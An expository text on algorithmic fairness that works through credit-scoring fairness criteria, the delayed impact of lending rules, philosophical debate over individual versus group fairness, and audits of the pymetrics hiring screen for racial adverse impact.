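| Equal opportunity | 472 and 60 | $20,590 | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 406 and 48 | $19,050 | 80.2% |
| Statistical parity | 490 and 70 | $19,000 | 69.8% |

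The first two rules differ on the real scores because people of different races with the same score repaid at somewhat different rates. Under both rules, black applicants who would have repaid were much less likely to qualify than others who would have repaid. Under parity, they were more likely to qualify.

Equal opportunity cost the lender less than a quarter of what parity did. Equalised odds cost more than twice as much as equal opportunity because the scores predicted default better for white borrowers than for minorities, and the rule limits the lender's accuracy for every group to what it can achieve for the group it predicts worst. Hardt and colleagues see a benefit in this, since it gives the lender a reason to collect better data on minorities. A lender that only maximises profit may not find this worthwhile for a small group.

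These percentages illustrate the rules and aren't forecasts for any bank. A borrower with an 18 per cent chance of falling behind on some account has only about a 2 per cent chance of defaulting on a particular new loan. Hardt and colleagues used the higher figure because it shows the difference between their two standards more clearly.

They also proved that their test can't identify why a score differs between groups. In one of their scenarios, the best score is a person's financial record plus a bonus for belonging to the favoured group. In the other, the best score is wealth, which differs between the groups. Scores, groups and repayments can have the same joint distribution in both scenarios, so no test that uses only those three can distinguish them. Correcting the score for equalised odds removes the bonus in the first scenario, so people with the same record get the same score. In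 the second, the same correction gives equally wealthy people different scores.

### What repayment records measure

Equal opportunity relies on the record of who repaid, and Hardt and colleagues warn that this record may be unreliable or biased. Even an accurate record may reflect earlier disadvantage. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Credit Access in the United States* by linking credit files to census and tax records for over 25 million Americans.

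In 2020 the average credit score was 719 for white people and 621 for black people. By age 30, 73 per cent of black people had recently been at least 90 days late on a debt, compared with 36 per cent of white people. The most common cause was unpaid household bills, such as phone and electricity, followed by medical bills. Differences in income and wealth explained at most 10 to 35 per cent of the gaps in late payment between groups.

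Childhood seems to matter more. Bakker and colleagues compared people whose families moved when they were different ages, and estimated that where people grew up accounts for over half of the differences in late payment between hometowns. The evidence that this extends to racial gaps is only suggestive. Still, a lender that equalises acceptance among repayers does not help people who would have repaid if they had grown up elsewhere.

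The study also tested whether the scores are biased, and the answer depends on the method. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61 per cent of black people and 47 per cent of white people fell seriously behind in the next four years, so the score underestimated black borrowers' risk on average. But among people with the same later repayment record, black people had started with lower scores than white people. An abstract of an earlier version of *Credit Access in the United States* acknowledges that the two methods point in opposite directions. The federal aptitude test produced the same pattern for black workers.

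### How a loan changes the borrower's score

A borrower who defaults is worse off too. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, built a model in which a repayment raises the borrower's credit score and a default lowers it. In their simulations, a repayment adds 75 points and a default takes away 150. A borrower with a chance $\rho$ of repaying can therefore expect a change of

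$$\Delta(\rho) = 75\rho - 150(1-\rho) = 225\rho - 150,$$

which is positive only if $\rho$ is above two-thirds. The model assumes that people who are refused a loan keep the same score.

Liu and colleagues add up these changes over everyone in a group who gets a loan and divide by the size of the group. They plot the result against the share of the group that gets loans, starting with the highest scorers, and call this the outcome curve. The curve rises while the next borrower's chance of repaying is above two-thirds, then falls.

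In the example, lending to the top band of group B (20 per cent of the group) raises the group's average score by 10.5 points. Lending to the top two bands raises it by 12 points, the largest possible gain. Borrowers in the third band have an even chance of repaying and lose 37.5 points each on average, so lending to them shrinks the gain. The gain falls to 10.5 points when 44 per cent of the group have loans and to zero at about 65 per cent. Lending to more people than that lowers the group's average score.

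A bank that maximises profit stops lending before the point on this curve where loans start to do harm if its loss from a default, relative to its gain from a repayment, is larger than the borrower's. The bank in the example needs an 80 per cent chance of repayment, while borrowers need only 67 per cent, so it leaves out 20 people in B whom a loan would probably help.

### When parity helps and when it harms

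Parity moves lending to B further along the curve. How far depends on the relative size of the groups, because the bank chooses the common lending rate that earns the most overall. Varying only B's share of the applicants, while keeping the proportions within each group the same, shows this effect.

| B's share of all applicants | Share of each group given loans under parity | Average score change in B | Effect on B compared with maximum profit |
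|---|---|---|---|
| Over a half | 20% | +10.5 | None |
| A quarter to a half | 40% | +12.0 | Helps |
| A sixth to a quarter | 60% | +4.5 | Smaller gain |
| Under a sixth | 70% | −3.75 | Scores fall |

When B is large, the bank reaches parity by cutting its lending to A, and B gains nothing. When B is small, the bank loses less by making bad loans to a few people in B than by refusing many profitable customers in A. Liu and colleagues proved the general result that parity harms the disadvantaged group whenever that group is a small enough part of the population, provided that lending to it at the other group's profit-maximising rate would lower the disadvantaged group's average score.

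Equal opportunity can do harm in the same way as parity, but it often expands lending less. When B makes up an eighth of the applicants, as in the original example, its average score rises by 10.5 points with no fairness rule, 8.9 under equalised odds and 4.5 under equal opportunity, and falls by 3.75 under parity. Liu and colleagues also found cases where parity helps and equal opportunity harms. Equal opportunity can even reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. This happens when a few of the group's members are very reliable and most of the others are not, so that a profit-seeking bank already accepts a larger share of the applicants who would repay from this group than from the other.

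They then ran the model on the 2003 credit scores, with black borrowers as 18 per cent of the population and white borrowers as 82 per cent. When a default cost the bank four times what a repayment earned, parity lowered the average score of black borrowers, while equal opportunity and maximum profit raised it by similar amounts. When a default cost ten times as much, the bank lent less to everybody, and none of the three rules lowered black borrowers' average score.

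The score distributions and repayment rates in this simulation are real, but the score changes of 75 and 150 points are assumptions. Liu and colleagues also used default on any account as a proxy for default on the new loan, so they probably overstate how often that happens. The model covers one round of lending and tracks only the average score, so it leaves out other benefits of the loan, such as a house or a degree.

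If a bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores, it lends that group too little, and parity then helps in a wider range of cases. Liu and colleagues give this as a reason to consider such rules. Later American evidence doesn't support the idea that scores are underestimated for black borrowers. Bakker and colleagues found that black borrowers fell behind on payments more often than white borrowers with the same score, but they note that another study found no such difference among mortgage applicants.

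Liu and colleagues suggest directly maximising the disadvantaged group's average score while limiting how much profit the bank gives up. In the example, the bank could lend to the top two bands in B. Their average score would rise by 12 points, and the bank would give up $1,000, compared with $6,500 under parity. But this needs a reliable forecast of how loans affect people. It also still treats applicants with equal scores differently, because the bank accepts those in B with a 0.7 chance of repaying and refuses those in A.

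### The cost of fairness methods on other credit data

*Fairness in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann, 2021) measured the cost of eight fairness methods on seven sets of credit records, each with 1,000 to 307,511 applicants. The two groups were applicants under 25 and older applicants. The table compares five of the methods with a model that has no fairness rule. The error gap is the difference between the groups' error rates, averaged over two kinds of error: lending to applicants who default and refusing applicants who would repay.

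| Method | Profit | Parity gap | Error gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prejudice remover | −4% | −12% | −9% |
| Disparate impact remover | −11% | −5% | −5% |
| Reweighing | −23% | −66% | −61% |
| Reject option classification | −31% | −75% | −75% |
| Equalised odds thresholds | −60% | −26% | +11% |

The prejudice remover is Kamishima and colleagues' penalty, and the disparate impact remover is Feldman and colleagues' repair. Reweighing resamples the training records so that good outcomes are equally common in both groups. Reject option classification changes decisions near the cut-off in favour of the disadvantaged group. The prejudice remover reduced profit the least, but Kozodoi and colleagues had tuned it for profit, and it closed little of the gap between the groups.

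Surprisingly, Hardt and colleagues' method, in the last row, cost the most and widened the error gap it is meant to close. Their theory assumes that the distribution of scores and outcomes is known, but a lender has to estimate it. In the smallest data set, each batch of records used to set the thresholds contained only about two dozen young applicants, which may partly explain the result.

Kozodoi and colleagues took the best available model at each level of fairness and found that a lender could bring the error gap below 0.2 by giving up about 5 per cent of its profit, while closing the gap completely cost more than 35 per cent. They consider the 5 per cent loss a reasonable trade-off, though a gap of 0.2 still allows error rates to differ by 20 percentage points. Their lender also faces smaller losses from defaults than the lender in Hardt and colleagues' study. It recovers everything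 in 55 per cent of defaults, so the average default costs it about as much as a repaid loan earns.

### Parity against equalised odds

Across Kozodoi and colleagues' models, the parity gap and the error gap had a correlation of 0.95, so a model that did well on one nearly always did well on the other. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, show why the two standards still conflict in the end. If a classifier satisfies equalised odds, both groups have the same $t$ and $f$, and a group with base rate $b_g$ has the selection rate

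$$s_g = b_g\,t + (1-b_g)\,f.$$

Subtracting one group's rate from the other's gives

$$s_A - s_B = (b_A - b_B)(t - f).$$

Parity therefore requires either equal base rates or $t = f$, which means that repayers and defaulters have the same chance of a loan. By the same algebra, the bank with 80 loans had to lend by lottery. The formula also shows that the conflict is small when base rates are close and grows as the classifier gets better at telling repayers from defaulters. A crude or biased model can therefore be improved on both standards for a while before a gain on one requires a loss on the other.

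Bargh and colleagues illustrate the choice with 8,000 invented mortgage applicants. A third of the 6,000 experienced workers would repay on time, and a tenth of the 2,000 young workers would. Each cell below gives the figure for experienced workers first, then the figure for young workers.

| Standards met | Applicants approved | Repayers approved | Defaulters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity and equalised odds | 30% and 30% | 30% and 30% | 30% and 30% |
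| Equalised odds | 43% and 34% | 70% and 70% | 30% and 30% |
| Parity and equal opportunity | 30% and 30% | 70% and 70% | 10% and 26% |
| Parity, with equal rates for defaulters | 35% and 35% | 45% and 80% | 30% and 30% |

The third row shows that parity and equal opportunity can both hold without a lottery. But the bank then approves 26 per cent of the young workers who will default, compared with 10 per cent of the experienced workers who will default. By Liu and colleagues' reasoning, a loan hurts the borrowers who default on it.

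Parity remains popular with auditors because they can check it without knowing who would have repaid. Bargh and colleagues, who work at the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, note that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights recommends a version of it for judging risk profiles. They advise auditors to estimate the base rates first. If the base rates differ, a system with the same error rates in both groups can still select them at different rates, and a system that selects both groups at the same rate must have different error rates for each, unless it chooses at random.

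## The rejected job applicant and whether the two principles conflict

The algebra shows when parity and similar treatment require different decisions, but not whether the people who lose out have a fair complaint. In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Binns (2020) considers an employer who uses a model to choose which job applicants to interview. The model's predictions favour men, so the employer adjusts the model, and as a result one man doesn't get an interview. He complains that women with very similar qualifications did.

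Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for 60 interviews. On the employer's test, the men average 70 points and the women 60, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. A single cut-off of 70.9 would give interviews to 46 men and 14 women. Parity requires 30 of each, so the cut-off rises to 75.2 for men and falls to 65.2 for women. The man who complains scored 74, which is above the single cut-off but below the men's cut-off under parity.

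### The case for his complaint

The man can appeal to Aristotle's principle that like cases deserve like treatment. A woman who scored 74 got an interview and he didn't, and the employer's records show no difference between them except sex. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* compares this kind of complaint to traditional arguments for colour-blindness. Someone who must meet a higher standard than members of another group to get the same loan may conclude that the lender has harmed them purely because of their skin colour.

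The complaint is also easy to document, because two application forms are enough. *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* argues that any failure of individual fairness should leave finite evidence. A lack of parity shows up only in the totals, so a rejected woman could not show it with just her own form and one man's.

How strongly he feels the unfairness is a poorer guide because, according to *Perceived Fairness in Networks* (2025), people feel unfairly treated only when they compare their results with those of their peers. A man who never heard about the women would feel no grievance, even though the employer had treated him the same way.

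He also cannot object merely that somebody almost identical did better. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) show in *On the (im)possibility of fairness* that a rule with only yes and no answers must treat some nearly identical people differently, as the bank's cut-off at a credit score of 650 did. The applicant's objection has to be that his sex made the difference.

### What the test score measures

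Friedler and colleagues distinguish the qualities a decision-maker cares about from the measurements it has. A college may want students with grit but have only their answers to a survey about it. In their framework, fairness means that people with similar true qualities get similar decisions. So whether the man is similar to the women he points to depends on how the test relates to ability.

One possible assumption, which they call "what you see is what you get", is that measured differences are real. In that case, the woman who scored 74 is as able as he is and a woman who scored 66 is less able, so his complaint succeeds.

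The rival assumption, "we're all equal", is that men and women have the same distribution of ability, so the gap of 10 points must come from the test. Suppose the test lowers every woman's score by 10 points. A woman with 66 is then as able as a man with 76, and every woman who got an interview is more able than the man who complains. His complaint fails under the principle he appealed to, because a single cut-off would have given him the place of a more able woman.

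Friedler and colleagues conclude that each assumption needs its own kind of rule. If the measurements are accurate, parity is unfair to individuals. If the measurements are biased against a group, treating people with similar measurements similarly passes the bias on. But parity is the right correction only if the groups really are equal. If women are on average 5 points less able and the test doubles that gap, a single cut-off favours some men over more able women, and parity favours some women over more able men.

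| Points the test takes off each woman's score | Men and women among the 60 most able | Matching cut-offs for men and women | The man who scored 74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46 and 14 | 70.9 and 70.9 | Gets an interview |
| 5 | 39 and 21 | 72.9 and 67.9 | Gets an interview |
| 10 | 30 and 30 | 75.2 and 65.2 | Doesn't |
| 15 | 21 and 39 | 77.9 and 62.9 | Doesn't |

The man belongs among the 60 unless the test takes off more than about 7.4 points. The last row illustrates Binns's point that biased measurements could hide that the lower-scoring group is the more able one. In that case, parity would not go far enough.

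Yeom and Tschantz doubt that either of the two original assumptions often holds in practice, and propose a range between them. Let $\alpha$ be the share of the recorded gap that is real, so that 0 means the groups are equal and 1 means the whole gap is real. For a yes-or-no outcome with recorded base rates $b_A$ and $b_B$, a model passes their test if

$$|s_A - s_B| \le \alpha\,|b_A - b_B|.$$

Suppose a company's records list 60 per cent of its men and 40 per cent of its women as good employees, and half of that gap is real. The test then allows the model's selection rates to differ by up to 10 percentage points. If the company wrongly assumes that none of the gap is real and imposes parity, Zhao and Gordon's bound implies that the model's error rate in identifying people who are actually good employees, averaged over men and women, is at least 5 per cent, half the real gap. If the company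 wrongly assumes that all of the gap is real, the test allows a difference of 20 points, twice what the real gap justifies.

This handles uncertainty about groups better than an all-or-nothing assumption, but it can't settle the man's case, because, like parity, it only compares totals.

### Disadvantage that began before the test

There can be an argument for parity even when a test measures ability accurately. Friedler and colleagues allow a second reading of "we're all equal", in which the groups do differ but the decision-maker should treat them as if they didn't, because the difference comes from things like a poor neighbourhood school. They use one axiom for both readings because the mathematics is the same.

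*On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2020) distinguishes "measurement bias" from "life's bias" because they raise different moral questions. Measurement bias is a distortion between people's ability and its measurement, while life's bias is whatever turns equal potential at birth into unequal ability. In the paper's hiring example, every group has the same potential for sales work, but members of one group have less money and more often have to take odd jobs instead of unpaid internships.

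Their argument for parity rests on responsibility. People don't control a biased test, so it seems unfair for its errors to disadvantage them. They don't control the family or school they start with either, so by the same reasoning those shouldn't disadvantage them. If groups start with equal potential and injustice produces the gap in ability, parity stops the employer's decision from passing the injustice on.

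The two kinds of bias have different consequences for the man. If the test is biased, a woman who scored 66 would do the job better than he would, and the employer gains by choosing her. If she scored 66 because she couldn't afford an internship, he would do the job better today. The employer then accepts a weaker candidate, and the man loses an interview, to offset an injustice that perhaps neither of them caused.

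People also disagree about which disadvantages are unjust. Luck egalitarians object to inequalities that people aren't responsible for, so they count many disadvantages as unjust. The philosopher John Rawls accepted some inequalities due to natural talent, provided that social class at birth played no part and the arrangement benefited the worst off. Some philosophers hold that the advantage children get from bedtime stories is never unjust, even if reading them is more common in some cultures than others.

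All this suggests that we should impose parity if and only if groups have equal potential and either measurement bias or unjust life's bias has separated them. Hertweck and colleagues state this rule and then reject it, using two examples with unbiased measurements.

In one example, every child has the same inherited risk of a severe disorder, but discrimination has forced mothers in one group to live near polluting factories, so more of their children develop it. A treatment before birth cures the disorder but causes monthly migraines, and a perfect predictor identifies exactly which pregnancies need it. The groups had equal potential and injustice caused the gap, but nobody has any reason to want a decision that departs from the prediction. Parity would be wrong because it would deny treatment to a child who needs it or give migraines to one who doesn't.

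In the other example, drones rescue people after a flood. One group lives mostly in a crowded city and the other in the suburbs, so the policy that saves the most lives gives the city group perhaps ten times the chance of rescue. Hertweck and colleagues think fairness calls for more equal chances even if no injustice led people to live where they do, because everyone needs rescue equally. They would compromise between equal chances and the number of lives saved, and they concede that this example is less conclusive than the medical one.

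Job interviews are not much like either case. Unlike the patients, the man and the women all want the same interviews, and an employer, unlike a rescuer, can reasonably prefer some applicants to others. Still, the examples show that the cause of a gap isn't enough to settle the matter. Hertweck and colleagues suggest also looking at how decisions distribute benefits and harms.

### One principle behind both measures

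Binns argues that treating similar people similarly and parity can serve the same egalitarian principle, that people shouldn't lose out because of circumstances beyond their control. The maxim "treat like cases alike" leaves open which similarities count, so whoever designs a similarity metric has to decide. If two applicants have the same exam mark but one took the exam in a second language, the designer might reasonably judge that applicant more able.

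The same reasoning extends to groups. If a college believes that disadvantage costs the members of group A an average of 100 points on the SAT, its metric can treat 1500 in group A as equal to 1600 in group B. An applicant from B can then lose a place to someone with a lower raw score under individual fairness too. If the college instead believes that the gap reflects people's own choices, it can use raw scores, or it can adopt a group measure called equal calibration, which requires a given prediction to mean the same chance of success in every group. Binns sets out the options like this:

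| Belief about the gap | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| It reflects personal choices | Similarity of raw scores | Equal calibration |
| It reflects unjust structures | Similarity of scores adjusted for group | Statistical parity |

Similarity of raw scores and statistical parity conflict over the interview because they reflect different beliefs about the gap. Combining adjusted scores with equal calibration could produce the opposite conflict. Binns concludes that the rejected man has no complaint unless he disputes the belief behind the adjustment.

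The man might answer that the employer should judge him as an individual and not as a man. Binns replies that no predictive model judges people as individuals. Some legal philosophers hold that justice requires a fresh look at each case, without generalising from earlier ones, but even an individually fair model predicts how he will do from how other people with his features did. It therefore still places him in a group, though a much smaller one than men. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute draws a related distinction between predictions from a person's own past and predictions from other people's data, and most machine learning makes the second kind.

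Some later technical work also brings the two families closer together. Kamishima (2023), in *Re-formalization of Individual Fairness*, expresses the maxim that like cases should be treated alike as an ordinary fairness criterion conditioned on the individual. *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* shows that Dwork and colleagues' condition is closely related to a group criterion, and argues that group criteria are at least as good at diagnosing bias as individual ones.

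This weakens the claim that only individual fairness respects individuals, but it doesn't fully answer the man's objection. He had some influence over his test answers but none over his sex. An egalitarian who cares about what people can control therefore has reason to treat generalisations based on test answers differently from those based on sex.

### Fleisher's objections to similarity as a definition

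Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, accepts that requiring similar treatment catches abuses that parity misses, but denies that similar treatment defines fairness. A college that rejects everybody treats similar people alike, and so does a court system that raises every defendant's risk score by the same amount for no reason. In both cases people could rightly call their treatment unfair. This objection does not defeat the applicant's complaint, because he needs only the weaker claim that treating similar people differently is evidence of unfairness, which Fleisher grants.

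The objection most relevant to the rejected applicant is that building a similarity metric requires prior moral judgments. Fleisher compares two universities. One uses a model that learned from past decisions to prefer white applicants, and its predictions are accurate because racism on campus and in the job market holds black students back. The other adds points to black applicants' SAT scores to account for bias in the test and less access to preparation. Each university can define a metric under which it treats similar people similarly, so distinguishing the two requires a prior view about fairness.

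Asking people to judge similarity doesn't avoid the problem. Averaging many judgments removes random errors but not a prejudice that most of the judges share. Fleisher therefore wants any metric learned from human judgments to be used alongside group measures, which can reveal a bias visible only in the totals.

His last objection is that some values have no common scale. An admissions committee can't choose between Bridget, who volunteers for charity, and Claire, who has the same grades and SAT score and wins science competitions. Claire then retakes the SAT and gains 20 points, and the committee still can't choose. If indecision means that two applicants are equally far from the ideal student, Bridget must be as far away as Claire both before and after the retake. But the retake brought Claire closer, so no set of distances fits.

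The argument depends on treating indecision as exact equality. A metric could instead place Bridget and both versions of Claire close together without making any two distances equal. Individual fairness would then require only that they have similar chances, which seems a sensible way to handle a hard choice.

### Whether the conflict disappears or moves

Binns mostly moves the conflict into the choice of metric. The 2018 survey *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* had already observed that defining the metric would seem to require solving a fairness problem in its own right. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) calls the similarity of two people an "essentially contested construct". The man and the employer can agree that similar people should be treated similarly and still disagree about whether a woman with 66 is similar to him. Binns nearly accepts this description, since he writes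 that the important difference is between worldviews.

Moving the conflict is still useful, because what a test measures is partly a question of fact. But agreeing about the groups does not settle who should get the interviews. Suppose men and women are equally able, and the model wrongly deducts 20 points for a career break, which half of the women and none of the men have had. The gap between their average scores is again 10 points.

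An employer who uses a separate cut-off for each sex will interview women who score above about 68.3. This satisfies parity, but about 28 of the 30 women interviewed will have had no career break. The man with 74 could fairly object to losing out to a woman with 70 and no break, and an able woman with a break could object even more strongly. If the employer instead gives the 20 points back to the women who lost them, the same cut-off of 75.2 works for both sexes. The employer then interviews 30 men, 15 women with breaks and 15 without, which satisfies parity and treats equally able people alike. The man with 74 is still not interviewed, but neither is anyone less able than him.

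So Binns is right that the principles need not conflict when the groups are equal. But his example of adding 100 points for everyone in a group has the same weakness as the separate cut-offs, because members who faced no disadvantage get the same bonus. The mathematical conflict also remains when groups still differ under the agreed metric.

Papers from 2025 and 2026 are divided on whether the two kinds of fairness conflict. Benítez-Peña and colleagues say the two share a goal but are "often mathematically incompatible". *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (2026) says they only appear to conflict and can complement each other. Its example of six loan applicants measures each kind separately, so a lender can check both, but it includes no rule for what to do when the measures conflict.

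*Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) comes closer to making the kind of correction that worked for the career breaks. It compares people in a fictitious and normatively desired ("FiND") world, where the protected attribute no longer affects the outcome and individual fairness holds. Dwork and colleagues instead judge similarity in the real world. Someone still has to decide what the desired world looks like and estimate each person's place in it, so the problem of choosing a metric becomes one of choosing causal assumptions.

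*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses a version of individual fairness that needs no metric. The decision-maker chooses among the permitted outcomes by lottery, which is fair if nobody's chance can rise without lowering the chance of someone no better off. Suppose the employer counts applicants who score at least 65 as qualified, and that 69 men and 31 women do. If the employer permits only shortlists of 30 qualified men and 30 qualified women, the fairest lottery gives each qualified man a 43 per cent chance and each qualified woman 97 per cent. The man who scored 74 now has some chance instead of none, but the difference between the sexes remains because it results from the employer's choice of which shortlists to permit.

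### Evidence that would decide a case

To find out whether the test underrates women, the employer needs to know how people with low scores would have performed. A researcher quoted by HR Dive recommends regularly letting a random subset of applicants through the first stage to see how they do. If women who score 66 perform as well as men who score 76, the test underrates women by about 10 points and the man's complaint fails. If they perform only as well as men who score 66, the test is accurate and he was the abler candidate. The measure of performance must also be fair, which it won't be if it consists of ratings by supervisors who favour men.

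If the test is accurate, the employer could investigate where the difference in ability comes from by checking whether the gap shrinks among men and women who had the same internships and training. A smaller gap would suggest that unequal opportunities explain part of the difference, although people who get internships may also differ in other ways.

Binns gives a lending example that involves both kinds of cause. In a bank's records, women repay less often than men, partly because clerks give men more time before recording a payment as late, and partly because women are more often single parents with unpredictable expenses. The bank could detect the leniency by comparing how long clerks waited in each case, and correct the records. But the single parents' records may be accurate, and more data can't settle whether the bank, or the men who would lose loans, should bear the burden of the single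 parents' disadvantage. Binns accepts that a decision-maker faced with such assumptions may conclude that it shouldn't use a model at all.

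## A hiring screen tested on four million applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 90 per cent of American employers use software to screen or rank job applicants. Few of the companies that sell this software let outsiders study its decisions. One exception is pymetrics, which screens applicants with online games and aimed to meet the four-fifths rule in every model it released. Auditors examined its code in 2020, and Bommasani and colleagues later obtained its recommendations on about 4 million real applications.

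### From games to a recommendation

An applicant to a company that uses pymetrics plays at least 12 short games. One involves popping balloons and measures willingness to take risks. Others measure traits such as processing speed, trust and altruism. Nobody wins or loses. The software records how each person plays and turns this into a list of features.

*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes how pymetrics builds a separate model for each job. The employer picks 50 to 100 of its best performers in the role, who play the same games as the applicants. A support vector machine then learns to tell these employees apart from a sample of other players in pymetrics' database, so applicants score high if they play like the employees. In the data that Bommasani and colleagues studied, a score above 0.5 counts as a recommendation, and about 58 per cent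 of applications got one. The average position drew 2,404 applications, so a hiring manager was unlikely to look at those that weren't recommended.

The model never uses anyone's race or sex as an input. After the games, pymetrics asks players for these details and builds a test set of over 10,000 people who answered, with equal numbers from each group. The company searches for a set of game features that predicts well and produces small differences between groups. Before a model is released, its impact ratio in the test set must be at least 0.8 at two cut-offs, one that half of people pass and one that the top 30 per cent pass. If no model qualifies, pymetrics reconsiders with the employer which employees to use as examples, or releases nothing.

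Feldman and colleagues' certificate covers data before anyone trains a model, whereas this test covers one finished model. But the test set contains different people from those who will apply for the job.

### What the auditors checked

Wilson led a team from Northeastern University that audited this process in the summer of 2020. pymetrics funded the audit through a grant to the university and had to pay it in full before seeing the findings. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, though according to the paper they did not alter the audit's methods or results.

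The auditors found that the code calculated the impact ratio correctly and that no model used race or sex as an input. They also posed as a dishonest client and submitted distorted employee data, but could not get a biased model past the test. The software did not prevent data scientists from carelessly releasing an untested model, but pymetrics required a checklist of over 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist.

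The auditors examined missing data most closely. Some groups had more of it than others, and pymetrics filled each gap with the median for all players, which might suit some groups better than others. When the auditors filled the gaps in other ways, the model they examined still met the four-fifths rule, even at a cut-off that only the top 20 per cent passed.

pymetrics passed the audit, but the auditors had agreed in advance not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule or to test combined groups such as black women. They did not examine whether the games predict performance at work. They also could not establish whether the test set resembled real applicants. pymetrics told them that it retested models on the people who actually applied and withdrew any that failed. The auditors thought this a reasonable safeguard, but it was outside the audit. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) later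 presented the case as an example of accountability done well.

### Testing each position separately

Bommasani and colleagues had data on real applicants, which the auditors lacked. Their records cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. pymetrics supplied the data but could not veto the findings.

They counted a position as showing adverse impact against a racial group if it met two conditions. The group had to fail the four-fifths rule against the most-selected group at that position, and the difference had to be statistically significant. To test significance, they calculated

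$$z = \frac{s_{\text{high}} - s_{\text{low}}}{\sqrt{\hat{p}\,(1-\hat{p})\left(\dfrac{1}{n_{\text{high}}} + \dfrac{1}{n_{\text{low}}}\right)}},$$

where $n_{\text{high}}$ and $n_{\text{low}}$ are the numbers of applicants in the two groups and $\hat{p}$ is the selection rate of both groups together. The usual threshold is 1.96, because chance alone produces a difference that large, in one direction or the other, about one time in twenty. With hundreds of positions to test, that would mean many false alarms. They therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which raises the bar so that no more than about 5 per cent of the flagged results should be false.

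The table covers positions where at least 30 applicants gave their race. The last column shows how many more recommendations the group would have received at the flagged positions if the models had selected its members at the top group's rate.

| Group | Selection rate, all positions pooled | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to them | Missing recommendations |
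|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 82 of 772 | 25.87% | 11,513 |
| Asian | 53.3% | 47 of 883 | 14.74% | 29,320 |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 6 of 748 | 1.56% | 647 |
| White | 58.3% | 4 of 877 | 0.82% | 1,519 |

Without the correction, the number of flagged positions rises to 136 for black applicants and 75 for Asian applicants. Differences between the sexes were much rarer, with 17 positions flagged for women and one for men. For black women, though, 44 per cent of applications went to positions that showed adverse impact against them. Part of that increase comes from comparing them with the highest of many combined groups instead of the highest of a few, but the 2020 audit left out combined groups like this one.

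Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to Fortune's request for comment (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*).

The figures are not counts of legal violations. Many applicants live outside the United States, and an American employer can defend a screen that has adverse impact, as the New Haven case showed. Bommasani and colleagues could not check whether the models were valid for the jobs or whether less discriminatory ones were available. About 60 per cent of applicants did not report their race, so the researchers think they undercounted the affected positions.

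The models produced these results even though they had passed a test for parity. In an interview with Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, guesses that the way people play acts as a proxy for race, but stresses that the study has no causal evidence. A friend of hers gave the balloon game as an example, since taking risks means something different to a person close to poverty. But a proxy that works the same way everywhere should also show up in the test set, so something must have differed between the test and real use. The most likely difference is the people. The black and white players in a worldwide database may differ less, or in other ways, than the black and white people who apply for one bank's analyst jobs.

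Choosing a model because it passes the test adds another risk, since some models will pass due to quirks of the test set. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths" Rule*, warn that such statistical tests raise extra problems, including gaming, when developers use them as a target and not just to check past decisions.

### How pooling hides the gaps

pymetrics had published figures of its own that showed no adverse impact, and Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled all the positions. The pooled rate for black applicants is 90 per cent of the rate for white applicants. A small example shows how badly a pooled figure can mislead.

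| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| First job | 80 of 100 (80%) | 180 of 300 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Second job | 60 of 300 (20%) | 14 of 100 (14%) | 0.70 |
| Both jobs pooled | 140 of 400 (35%) | 194 of 400 (48.5%) | 1.39 |

Both jobs fail the four-fifths rule to B's disadvantage, yet B has the higher pooled rate. An auditor who saw only the bottom row would conclude that the screen harms A, whose pooled rate is 0.72 of B's. The reversal happens because most of B applied for the job that accepts most people, while most of A applied for the one that turns most people away. A group's pooled rate is the average of its rates in each job, weighted by where its members applied:

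$$s_B = 0.75 \times 0.60 + 0.25 \times 0.14 = 0.485.$$

For A, the weights are reversed. The pooled comparison therefore mixes how the screen treats people with which jobs they apply for.

Testing each job separately has a weakness too, because it can miss disparities in jobs with few applicants. Here $z$ is 3.6 in the first job and 1.3 in the second, so the study's definition would flag only the first. At the same selection rates, the second job would need about 860 applicants instead of 400 to reach significance before any correction. A vendor with many small clients could therefore disadvantage a group at every one without triggering the test. Adding up the missing recommendations across jobs avoids both problems. If the screen had accepted B at A's rate in each job, 260 people in B would have passed instead of 194, a shortfall of 66.

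Averaging can hide large gaps at a minority of positions without a reversal as dramatic as this one, if the gaps at the other positions are small. In the pymetrics data, black applicants submitted 39,986 applications to the 82 flagged positions and received 11,513 fewer recommendations than they would have at the top group's rate, an average gap of 29 percentage points. These positions received about a quarter of black applicants' applications. If there were no gap at the other positions, the average gap over all positions would be only about 7 points, which leaves an impact ratio near 0.87.

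Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, gives a different example, in which a tool often recommends black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, so the two patterns cancel out. Bana told Smith that this was roughly what they found. Some cancelling may have happened, but dilution probably explains more, because positions that strongly favoured black applicants over white ones would show adverse impact against white applicants, and only four positions did.

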